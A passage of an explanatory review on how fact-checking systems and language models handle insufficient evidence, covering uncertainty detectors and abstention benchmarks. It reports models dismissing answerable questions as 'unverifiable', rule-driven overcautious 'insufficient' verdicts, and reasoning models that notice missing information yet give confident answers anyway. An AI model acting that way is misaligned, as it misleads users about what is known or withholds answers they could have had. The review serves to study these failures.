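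Real datasets may mix several methods, so Qiu and colleagues also tested mixtures. Training on empty markers, unrelated passages and sentences from predictable positions gave a recall of 0.178 on the hard cases. Training on near misses and cited papers gave 0.770, and training on all five gave 0.915. The verifier trained on all five still had a lower F1 on near misses (0.80) than on empty markers (0.90).

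### Fine-tuning can remove an ability

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model trained to follow instructions, correctly labelled 52 of the 54 hard cases "not enough information" without training on this task, partly because it used that label too often. On the main test sets, it gave that answer 45.3% of the time, although only 34.5% of the claims had that label, and it missed many refuted claims.

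Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, changed this. The researchers used 831 examples and varied only the text beside the 294 NEI claims. After training on empty markers, the model's average recall on the hard cases fell from 0.963 to 0.011, while its score on empty markers was perfect. Recall fell much less after training on near misses and cited papers, to 0.900, and after training on a mixture of all five methods, to 0.856. These last two models were also much better than the original at recognising refuted claims, with an F1 of nearly 0.8 compared with 0.53. Fine-tuning a capable model on a badly built dataset can therefore weaken the skill the dataset was meant to improve. The experiment covers only one model of this type, and it is small by current standards.

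### How much can 54 cases show?

These samples are enough to show large differences. A result of 0 out of 54 is compatible with a true recall of up to about 6.6%, and the 95% interval for training on near misses runs from 59% to 79%. But the gap between near misses (0.691) and cited papers (0.679) is less than one case, and the gap between the original Qwen model and its best fine-tuned version is about three cases.

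The 54 cases also can't show how often a live search returns text of this kind, because the researchers selected them for difficulty. They can't show which kinds of insufficiency are hardest either, because the two annotators agreed on the kind in only 55% of cases, though they agreed on whether the evidence was insufficient in 95%.

The results were quite different on a second set of human-checked cases, which has 114 claims, each paired with non-supporting text, usually a single sentence, from the document that contains the real evidence. The DeBERTa verifier trained on empty markers had a recall of 0.898 on this set. The non-supporting texts averaged 24 words or word pieces, compared with 217 in the pool that supplied the 54 cases, and I suspect that the verifier had learned to treat any short text as missing evidence. Another small model, RoBERTa, recognised all 114 cases after training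 on sentences from predictable positions, but it gave the right verdict less than 1% of the time when it saw the same claims with their proper evidence. A verifier can therefore reach the right label by a shortcut even when humans have checked that label.

### Removing a phrase from good evidence

In the earlier *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues took evidence that was sufficient to check a claim and removed part of it. One claim is that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005. Wikipedia gives the year as 1935, which refutes the claim. Without the words "in 1935", Wikipedia's sentence still reads naturally but no longer gives the year.

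The researchers trained three small models on FEVER, HOVER and VitaminC, which is built from factual edits to Wikipedia. They took claims that all three models had judged correctly, deleted a phrase or a sentence from the evidence, and ran the models again. Annotators then decided whether the remaining text was enough to judge the claim. The resulting test set is called SufficientFacts.

In 1,000 of the cases, all three models still classified the evidence as sufficient, but the annotators judged it insufficient in 430 of them (43%). In another 1,000, all three models classified the evidence as insufficient, and the annotators agreed in 972. A unanimous "insufficient" was therefore much more reliable than a unanimous "sufficient". The 43% depends on how many of the deletions removed something important, so it can't be taken as an error rate for ordinary use.

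When the models unanimously judged evidence sufficient, they were wrong more often if a whole sentence had been deleted than if a shorter phrase had. They were wrong in 156 of 200 cases where a sentence was deleted from the evidence for a *HOVER* claim, and in about 50 of 200 cases in each dataset for shorter deletions. Among the shorter deletions, the models did worst on adverbs, detecting only 21% of the important omissions. For example, the evidence for the claim that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers* is insufficient without the word "heavily", because it then shows only that he helped to revise it. The models detected missing dates most often, at 63%.

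Atanasova and colleagues also used deletions to make extra training examples. Training on these raised the F1 of one of the models, BERT, from 58 to 75 (out of 100) on the shortened *HOVER* evidence, and by about one point on the ordinary test. The training and test examples again came from the same method, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to near misses.

### Real claims

AVeriTeC consists of claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which seven systems checked 1,000 such claims from 2024. Each system searched a prepared collection of web pages and labelled each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". The systems had to run on a single graphics card and take no more than a minute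 per claim.

On the claims labelled "not enough evidence", the best system scored 0.10, two others scored 0.07 and 0.02, and the remaining four scored zero. The seven systems averaged 0.03 on these claims, compared with 0.28 on refuted claims and 0.22 on supported ones.

These scores understate how often the systems gave the right verdict. A verdict earned a point only if the system had also retrieved more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence, so a system that found nothing and correctly answered "not enough evidence" would normally have scored zero. Teams also had little reason to work on this verdict, because only 4.2% of the claims had that label, while 71.9% were refuted. The best system's score of 0.10 on the label amounts to about four claims. Some teams left the label out. To save time, another team used only the similarity between the claim and the retrieved text to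 decide when evidence was missing or conflicting, and it scored zero on both labels.

In a smaller, more direct check, people, mostly members of the competing teams, read samples of the retrieved evidence and gave their own verdicts. Where they judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had answered "refuted" 40.5% of the time, "supported" 29.7% and "not enough evidence" only 24.3%. The systems had therefore reached a definite verdict in about 70% of these cases, although the percentages imply a sample of just 37.

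### Errors before and after the search

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed 293 claims through each stage of a fact-checking system. The claims came from FEVER, its deliberately trickier successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. The system had a search step, a controller that decided whether to search again, a judge that read the evidence, and rules that checked the judge's verdict. The judge was the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an open model.

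In the first experiment, the system searched small collections that held only the evidence annotators had marked. Of the 65 NEI claims from the two FEVER datasets, 39 had nothing on their subject in the collection, and the system got one wrong. The other 26 had evidence for a closely related claim in the collection, and the system got 15 wrong. Nobody had trained this model on empty markers, so bad training examples can't fully explain such errors.

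When the system had to search all of Wikipedia, it got 14 of the same 65 claims right, down from 49. It did little better on 238 other NEI claims not used in its development, recognising 67 (28%).

Some of these errors may come from incorrect labels, since a system that searches all of Wikipedia may find evidence that FEVER's hurried annotators missed. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the evidence justified the system's definite verdicts, so their figures measure disagreement with the labels.

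### When a rule gives the verdict

A system can also report that evidence is insufficient when it has enough. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as the verdict. The system accepts "supported" only if the judge has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. The judge had marked none, so the system changed the verdict to "not enough information".

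In the small collections, 34 claims that were supported or refuted received a verdict of insufficient evidence, even though the judge had all the annotated evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the judge itself gave no definite verdict. For example, it had a passage that described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, but did not treat this as refuting the claim that it was a horror film, which is defensible because a film can be both. In the other 18 cases, the judge gave a definite verdict, but a rule overrode it.

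The most harmful rule was meant for claims about what somebody had said. Words such as "said" and "declared" triggered a second check on whether the evidence established the speaker, the statement and the time. This check overrode ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the program treated "states" as a verb.

The rules replaced 24 verdicts in this experiment. Ten went from correct to wrong, five went from wrong to correct, and nine were wrong before and after. On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. Searching again didn't help, because the evidence had already been retrieved. The more elaborate search procedures made two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving accuracy.

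The share of "not enough information" verdicts that comes from the judge rather than the rules depends on the model. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence for the 293 claims, 215 of which were supported or refuted. The system labelled between 17 and 82 of those 215 "not enough information", depending on the model. Across all ten models, the rules produced only 85 of the 476 such verdicts, and the judges gave the rest. This comparison used an earlier version of the system, without the check on reported speech. Nobody confirmed that the evidence was complete, so some of the judges' verdicts may have been right.

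A rule that can only default to "insufficient" also discards useful information. In five of the 33 cases with complete evidence, the judge's verdict contradicted its own reading of the passages, as it did for Labor Day. Taking the verdict from that reading would have given the right answer in all five.

### What a benchmark has to disclose

Suppose a benchmark has 100 NEI examples, 90 with empty markers and 10 with near misses. A verifier trained on empty markers will recognise about 90 of the 100. If the proportions are reversed, the same verifier will recognise about 10. An NEI score therefore means very little without a description of how the benchmark's examples were made.

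Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting:

- the method behind each NEI example, with a separate score for each method and the worst of these scores
- whether simple features, such as length or the number of shared words, give the label away
- which examples people have checked, with margins of error if there are few of them
- how often the verifier wrongly answers "supported" or "refuted" when evidence is insufficient
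- which model was tested and what it was trained on

I would also report how often annotators agree on whether a claim is "refuted" or has "not enough information" (NEI), since in *HOVER* they often disagreed. The benchmark should also state what share of its claims are NEI, which collection the system searches, and whether a correct verdict counts without matching evidence.

Pavlíček and colleagues recommend that a complete system record its verdict both before and after any rules change it. In their system, this record showed that eight of the 33 mistaken "insufficient" verdicts came from the check on reported speech. Based on the final accuracy score, those errors had seemed to come from an overly cautious judge.

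## Does a model's own uncertainty point to the same queries?

All the checks so far compare an answer with outside text. Other methods measure how uncertain a model is about its own answer, which requires no outside text. If models were uncertain about exactly those queries whose answers nobody can check, a system could find those queries by measuring the model's uncertainty instead of searching for evidence.

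But uncertainty and checkability are separate properties. In the table's hypothetical setup, a model answers each question ten times and counts as confident if its answers agree.

| | The reference material settles the answer | The reference material does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is confident | What is the capital of Australia? All ten answers are Canberra, and any atlas confirms it. | Who was Abdus Sattar Khan's father? All ten answers give the same name, but the only source at hand is an obituary that doesn't mention him. |
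| The model is uncertain | Which joke did an editor remove from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008? The answers give seven different phrases, but the page's public edit history contains the right one. | How warm will Dhaka be at noon on 1 June 2050? The answers give eight different temperatures, and no record exists yet. |

The row depends on the model and the query, and the column depends on the reference material. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) had a language model compare collections of web pages of different sizes for 100 subjects. On average, 20 pages held 41% of the information in 200. A verifier who reads 200 pages instead of 20 can therefore settle some claims that were open before, even though the model is the same. Conversely, a newer model might give one consistent answer where an older one gave seven, even though the reference material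 is the same.

A system that relied only on uncertainty would accept the name of Khan's father and flag the joke, even though a search could have found it. How much this matters depends on how well the measures of uncertainty work and how often uncertain answers are also uncheckable.

### Asking the same question ten times

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the variation between a model's repeated answers to detect those that are both wrong and arbitrary. *HalluScan* (2026), which compares methods for detecting false answers, describes a simple version of their measure:

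1. Sample *K* answers to the same question.
2. Have a second model check each pair of answers. If each implies the other, put them in the same cluster, so that "Paris" and "It's the city of Paris" count as one answer.
3. Divide the size of each cluster by *K* to get its share, *p*.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares:

H = − Σ *p* · log₂ *p*

If ten answers split 8 to 2 between two meanings, the semantic entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give the maximum, 3.32. *HalluScan* divides by the maximum, which puts the 8–2 split at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would score 1.

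If a model is asked what sport Mia plays, it might answer "basketball" eight times and "volleyball" twice. The entropy formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so "volleyball" may be correct. The split may also come from the question, because the model's input may mention two people called Mia. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out the opposite problem, that five identical wrong answers have zero entropy, just as five identical right answers do.

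### Asking before the answer

Sampling ten answers is slow, and some systems need to decide whether to search before the model has written anything. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues explored whether models could learn to predict if they would answer a question correctly before attempting it. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, developed a version that needs no extra training. They ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately and tell it to respond only "Yes" or "No". A program reads the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" before the model writes either word.

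A network processes text in layers, and the program can compute this probability at every layer for every word of the query. The method, called Internal Confidence, takes a weighted average of these values, with most of the weight on the last layer and the last word.

Chen and colleagues tested Internal Confidence on two sets of factual questions and one of maths problems, using three small models. They counted a model as able to answer a question if its most probable answer matched the answer key. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. Guessing would give 50%. Internal Confidence averaged between 59.8% and 67.1%, depending on the model.

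The method's main advantage is speed. For the largest of the three models, it took 0.3 seconds per maths problem, compared with 152 seconds for semantic entropy, and was also more accurate (66.8% against 60.0%). In the paper's own results, the probability of the whole answer did slightly better on these problems, at 68.5%, although the paper calls the method's score the best. On both sets of factual questions, the method did worse than seven of the eight methods that first generate an answer.

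### Reading the network's internal state

Other methods use a *probe*, a small classifier that takes in numbers from inside the network. Researchers train it on questions with known answers to predict whether the model will be right. These internal numbers also reflect things unrelated to knowledge. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, plotted them for one set of queries. The plot clearly separated queries with a retrieved document from queries without one, but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

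GRADE therefore uses gradients, which show how each of a network's weights would have to change to make a given output more or less likely. Training uses gradients to update a model, but GRADE only measures them:

1. It runs the query through the model and computes a loss. Before the model answers, the loss is how widely the probabilities for the next word are spread. After the model answers, the loss is how improbable its own answer was.
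2. It computes the gradient of this loss at each layer.
3. It estimates how many independent directions of change the gradient contains. In the version that runs before the answer, directions with strengths of 10, 5 and 5 count as 20 / 10 = 2.
4. It divides this by a similar count for the layer's internal state, so that long queries don't get high values merely because they are long.
5. It gives the ratios from all layers to a probe.

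The probe is based on the idea that the ratios change differently from layer to layer when a query requires knowledge the model lacks than when the model can already answer it. It relies on these changes because the ratios themselves barely differ between the two kinds of query.

On Llama 3.1 8B and real Google queries, the version of GRADE that runs before the model answers had an AUROC of 88.8%, compared with 66.9% for Internal Confidence. The comparison favours GRADE, because its probe was trained on labelled examples, while Internal Confidence uses none. Wang and colleagues also left out borderline questions. For most datasets, they sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right at least 80% or at most 20% of the time.

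A further test used 500 queries to which a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Self-consistency, which checks whether repeated answers agree, detected none of them. A measure that adds up the uncertainty of each word detected 32.8%, an earlier probe 67.5% and GRADE 72.6%.

The 0% follows from how the queries were chosen, since a method that looks for disagreement can't find any among identical answers. It still shows that the method misses every error a model repeats consistently. The 72.6% is harder to interpret because all 500 answers were wrong, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. If a model answered 1,000 queries with complete consistency and got 900 right, GRADE would catch about 73 of the 100 errors. If it also flagged a fifth of the right answers, consistent with its overall accuracy of 71 to 83% on factual questions, it would raise 180 false alarms,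 and only 29% of its flags would be correct.

### Detectors find the doubts a model already expresses

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting false answers. They first sorted each model's wrong answers by repeating the question in up to 30 wordings, with varied instructions and amounts of randomness. If any variant produced the right answer, they called the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from an experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no variant produced the right answer but some responses expressed doubt, they classed the error as expressed uncertainty. They called the remaining errors, where every variant gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, "confabulations".

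The detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error, so they were best at finding cases where a reader could often have seen the doubt in the text. Signals from inside the network were more informative about confabulations than signals from the output, which fits GRADE's results. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on the subject. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish confident errors from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

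Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for wrong answers that are arbitrary and therefore likely to change from one run to the next. An error that the model repeats on every run can be a confabulation under Kim and colleagues' definition, but semantic entropy can't detect it.

### Why rare topics are often both uncertain and uncheckable

The two properties still tend to go together, because a subject that few people have written about gets little coverage in both the training data and the reference material. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews what happens to such subjects. A few topics dominate the web, and most facts appear rarely.

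The early evidence was about accuracy. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered a question correctly more often when more of their training documents were relevant to it. Models were also more accurate about the more popular subjects in PopQA, a question set covering subjects of varying popularity. The 2024 study WildHallucinations found that models made more errors about subjects without Wikipedia pages.

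*TailNLG* (2026) connects sparse reference material to uncertainty more directly. It sorts subjects by how many facts are recorded about them in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, from those with many, such as London, to those with few, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel. Models had higher *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly they predict a text, for the subjects with few facts. Part of the difference may come from unfamiliar names, which are hard to predict whatever else a model has learned.

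For *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), researchers extracted a database of facts from a language model and looked up 1,000 of the subjects in Wikidata, which lacked 36.8% of them. Subjects that the model had rarely mentioned were missing somewhat more often. The published percentages imply that Wikidata lacked about 41% of the subjects mentioned once and 31% of those mentioned more often. The researchers treat the missing subjects as knowledge that goes beyond Wikidata, but the model could have invented some of them, as with LLMpedia's unresolved claims.

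More recent models have the same difficulty with obscure subjects. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models questions about randomly chosen Wikidata subjects. A typical question asks for an overview of Robin Williams that includes his occupation, place of birth and children. A model gets a point for each of the three facts, or a single point if it says it can't answer. GPT-5 scored highest, with 65.6% after an adjustment for difficulty. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well score higher.

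The researchers estimated each question's difficulty from its type and its subject's popularity, measured by page views, the number of recorded facts, the number of references and similar statistics. The estimate had a rank correlation of −0.40 with the models' scores, so models tended to do worse on questions rated more difficult. Several of these statistics also measure how much information a verifier could use to check an answer. But the correlation is moderate, and it concerns wrong answers, which a model may give with complete confidence.

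Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, come closer to a direct test. They used three question sets that included questions people had labelled unanswerable, and flagged a question if the model's word choices had high entropy. This method caught between 56.5% and 78.2% of the unanswerable questions, whereas using the models' stated confidence caught only 15.9% to 30.2%. However, entropy scored lower on answerable questions, at 61 to 80% compared with 96 to 99% for stated confidence.

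Even the higher figures may partly reflect the length of the answers rather than missing knowledge. Wang and Lu's thresholds, 40 and 170, are far too large for the entropy of a single word, so their measure presumably adds up the entropy over the whole answer. A long answer would then score high whatever it contained, and questions without a known answer often invite long discussions. The models were also small and are now old.

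### Where the correlation breaks

Popular misconceptions are the clearest exception. Suppose a model has seen the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains many times in training, and always gives it as the answer. The answer is confident but wrong, and it is easy to check because any good reference work refutes it. The query therefore belongs in the same cell of the table as the one about the capital of Australia.

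*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about such misconceptions, semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The difference was in the expected direction but too small to be of much use, with an AUROC of 58%, while probes reached 77% to 92%. In Chen and colleagues' test, the yes-or-no probability did worse than chance on TruthfulQA for two small models, with 39.6% and 43.3%. These models tended to give "Yes" a higher probability on questions they then got wrong.

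A model can also be uncertain about answers that are easy to check, such as those about events after its training. Newspapers may have covered an election in detail, but a model trained the year before can only guess the winner. Data voids can cause the opposite mismatch. A model trained on pages by people promoting a new term could give consistent answers about the subject even though hardly any reliable reference material on it exists.

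Models can also be confidently wrong about obscure subjects. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined such errors by checking how high the right answer ranked among the words the model could have produced. For common facts, the median rank was 5 or 6. For the rarer facts in PopQA, it was 16 for one model and 42 for another, and for the second model, about a third of the right answers were outside the top 100. When a model gets a common fact wrong, the right answer often ranks high enough that sampling again or rewording the question may produce it. The model may not know a rare fact at all, and a verifier is less likely to find a source that exposes the mistake.

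Joren and colleagues improved accuracy by combining a sufficiency verdict with the model's confidence. This also suggests that the two signals differ, because the verdict couldn't have helped if confidence already contained the same information.

### Can a model tell why it is uncertain?

A model's uncertainty would be a better guide to uncheckable queries if the model could also identify its cause. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o recognised most ambiguous queries but missed most cases in which documents were lacking. When it named ambiguity as the cause, it was right 41% of the time, which is barely better than a guess because about 38% of the benchmark's queries were ambiguous. Llama-3-70B named ambiguity even more readily. It recognised 97% of the ambiguous queries, 12% of those with missing documents and 2% of those beyond its own ability.

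Liu and colleagues proposed an indirect method in which the model first writes the follow-up question whose answer would help it most. If that question has a single factual answer, the system searches for it. If several answers would fit, the system asks the user. If the follow-up only repeats the original question, the model probably hasn't understood the material and should reason for longer.

In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 18 models and more than 3,500 questions. A model could answer, reply "data uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, or reply "model uncertain" if the question had a definite answer that the model couldn't reach. They calculated an F1 score from 0 to 100 for each of the two replies. A model scored low on "model uncertain" if it gave wrong answers or replied "data uncertain" when it should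 have replied "model uncertain".

| Model | Type of question | Answers correct | F1, "data uncertain" | F1, "model uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Knowledge | 32.3% | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o | Knowledge | 10.4% | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Knowledge | 8.3% | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Maths | 78.9% | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with long reasoning | Maths | 80.0% | 68.1 | 0.0 |

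Gemini 3 Flash answered the most knowledge questions correctly but was much worse than GPT-4o at recognising its limits. Long reasoning made Qwen3-235B slightly more accurate at maths but reduced its score for recognising its limits to zero. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for difficult reasoning leads models to treat every problem as solvable and so to attribute their failures to the question.

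The question about the joke on Wikipedia's dragon page comes from this test. It has a definite answer, but models that lacked it often described the question as "vague" or "unverifiable". A system that accepted such a reply would record the query as having insufficient information, although the page's edit history contains the answer. Models also made the opposite mistake on a problem that compares how much chocolate two people make but never states how much either makes in an hour. They often introduced symbols for the missing quantities, then attributed their failure to work them out to their own limitations.

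Training can reduce these mistakes. Ren and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on maths problems, rewarding it for right answers and for correctly naming the source of its uncertainty. Its "model uncertain" score rose from 23.3 to 53.5 on maths and from 7.6 to 20.7 on knowledge questions, with no loss of accuracy.

Neither reply describes a question that has an answer but no available source recording it. By the study's definitions, the question of Khan's father's name would count as "model uncertain", because it has one right answer. The natural next step would be to search for the name, but the search would fail. The "model uncertain" reply would be correct, but it would not show whether anyone could check the model's answer.

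### What tests with an answer key leave out

Computing semantic entropy requires no answer key, and Farquhar et al. wanted a method that would work even on questions whose answers humans might not know. But measuring how often high entropy goes with a wrong answer requires one. Chen et al., Wang et al., and Kim et al. compared the models' answers with known answers to decide which detections were right.

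Benchmarks also tend to exclude poorly documented subjects. Robertson and colleagues skipped any subject with fewer than three usable facts in Wikidata. Giordano and Razniewski required at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. These rules make grading possible, but they remove the subjects on which verifiers are most likely to lack evidence.

These detectors may therefore be more or less accurate on uncheckable queries than their published figures indicate. Guesses about obscure subjects may vary more from run to run, which would make them easier to detect. But *The Alignment Paradox* suggests that when models are confidently wrong about such subjects, their internal states contain less trace of the right answer.

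Detectors don't always transfer well even between benchmarks. The version of GRADE that runs before the answer lost a good deal of accuracy when Wang and colleagues trained its probe on one set of simple factual questions and tested it on another. For TruthfulQA, Chen and colleagues found that the most informative layers were in the middle of the network instead of at the end. Adjusting Internal Confidence accordingly raised the two below-chance results to 56.4% and 63.2%, but it required 100 questions with known answers, which aren't available for queries that nobody can check.

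A partial substitute is to save a model's answers and uncertainty on questions that nobody can settle yet, then grade the answers when new evidence appears. This would test the detectors on queries that were uncheckable at the time. It would leave out queries for which evidence never appears, and these may be the most obscure.

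## When should a system decline to answer, and do models do it?

Finding a gap in the evidence, or in a model's knowledge, helps only if the system then acts on it. Detection means recognising that information is missing, and abstention means declining to give a definite answer for that reason. Language models often detect that information is missing but give a definite answer anyway.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog after a vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A system could ask for the weight, or look it up if it has access to the vet's records. It could give an example dose, such as 50 mg for a 10-kilogram dog, and warn the owner to adjust it to the dog's actual weight. It could also pass the question to the vet,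 or decline to answer.

Asking is best here because the owner can weigh the dog. Asking the user for the name of Abdus Sattar Khan's father would be useless, because the user presumably doesn't know it either.

Published abstention rates count different sets of these actions. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that avoids a direct answer as abstention, including one with caveats or a partial answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) lists clarifying, abstaining, escalating and refusing as separate alternatives.

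### The threshold for answering

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

*p* · 1 − (1 − *p*) · *k*

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *k*) is greater than *k*, so the system should answer only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer loses 3 points (*k* = 3), the threshold is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance has 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold rises to 90%. C. K. Chow published the classic analysis of this trade-off in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

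Abstaining is rarely worth exactly zero points. If the best alternative to answering is worth *v* points, the same algebra gives a threshold of (*k* + *v*) / (1 + *k*). With *k* = 3, the threshold rises to 90% if the system can ask a question instead and doing so is worth 0.6 points on average. If declining loses the user half a point, the threshold falls to 62.5%.

### Risk and coverage

To apply the rule, a developer can rank queries by the system's confidence and have the system answer only those above a cut-off. Each cut-off has its own coverage and *risk*, the share of the system's answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every cut-off.

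Suppose a system ranks 20 queries. It gets the first ten right, four of the next six, and one of the last four.

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Risk | Score, *k* = 0 | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 14 | 2 | 12.5% | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| 100% | 15 | 5 | 25% | 15 | 10 | 0 |

Of these three cut-offs, answering everything is best if errors carry no penalty, answering 80% is best if each error loses 1 point, and answering half is best if each error loses 3. The curve depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores were random, the risk would stay around 25% at every coverage, and abstaining would only reduce the number of answers.

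### Why many tests reward guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. This sets *k* to 0, so the threshold is also 0 and a model should always guess. A random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday scores about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing.

In a hypothetical test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, two models can each answer 60 correctly without guessing. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 10 right by luck, so it scores 70%. The other abstains on those 40 and scores 60%. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first model's 30 wrong answers reduce its score to 70 − 90 = −20, and the second still scores 60.

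Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods after the later stages of training, because developers select models that do well on these tests. They propose that benchmarks deduct points for errors and include the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can set its threshold for answering to match.

### When nobody knows the probability

The rule requires *p*, and developers can convert a confidence score into *p* only by grading answers to questions with an answer key.

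Suppose that on a benchmark, a model is right 90% of the time when its ten samples agree. With *k* = 3, the system should answer whenever all ten agree. But if answers with that agreement are right only half the time for poorly documented people, the system should decline to name Khan's father. Nobody can tell which figure applies, because grading the answers would require the reference material that is missing.

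If *p* could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the expected score for answering is between −1 and 0.6. A cautious developer would have the system answer only if the lowest plausible value of *p* were above the threshold, so here the system would decline. The developer also has to estimate *k*, and an error that nobody can catch may do harm for longer than one that a reader can find by looking up the answer.

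### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Each unanswerable question has no known answer, rests on a false premise, concerns events after the model's training, asks for an opinion, lacks necessary context or leaves the user's intention unclear. They made some of the maths and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, so a word problem might ask only how many apples are left.

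They tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a human-checked sample. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details removed. Model size made almost no difference to recall, even between the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

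The best-known result concerns *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long chain of steps before answering. Abstention fell by 24% on average after this training, and it also fell on maths and science questions. That figure comes from only two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, each compared with the model it was made from. The comparison isolates the effect of the training well, but two open models from early 2025 can't establish how large the effect is in other models.

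Longer reasoning made s1.1 more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but the model still gave a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved recall without many more unnecessary abstentions.

The benchmark labels each question as one on which a model should or shouldn't abstain, regardless of how likely the model is to answer correctly. For example, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that a model with 30 billion parameters answered roughly 60 to 70% of MediQ's cases correctly from the incomplete information alone. At 65%, answering is better than abstaining if an error loses 1 point, but worse if it loses 3. A doctor would presumably set a much higher penalty than that, but a recall near zero doesn't show that the models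 had no basis for their answers.

### Detecting the gap and answering anyway

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and abstention separately. The study used a language model to check whether a chain of reasoning mentioned the missing information and whether the final answer was an abstention. Two open reasoning models detected about half of the gaps in information but abstained on only about a fifth of the incomplete questions. When they detected a gap, they still gave an answer about 60% of the time.

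The researchers tried three remedies. The first was a prompt that told the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information. The second was plain reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for abstaining on incomplete questions and for answering complete ones correctly. The third, *Judge-then-solve*, combined such rewards with training the model to begin with a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable" and to stop immediately if it was "unanswerable".

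| Model | Method | Gaps detected | Abstained on incomplete questions | Answered complete questions | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 91.8% |
| | Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| | Judge-then-solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
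| | Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
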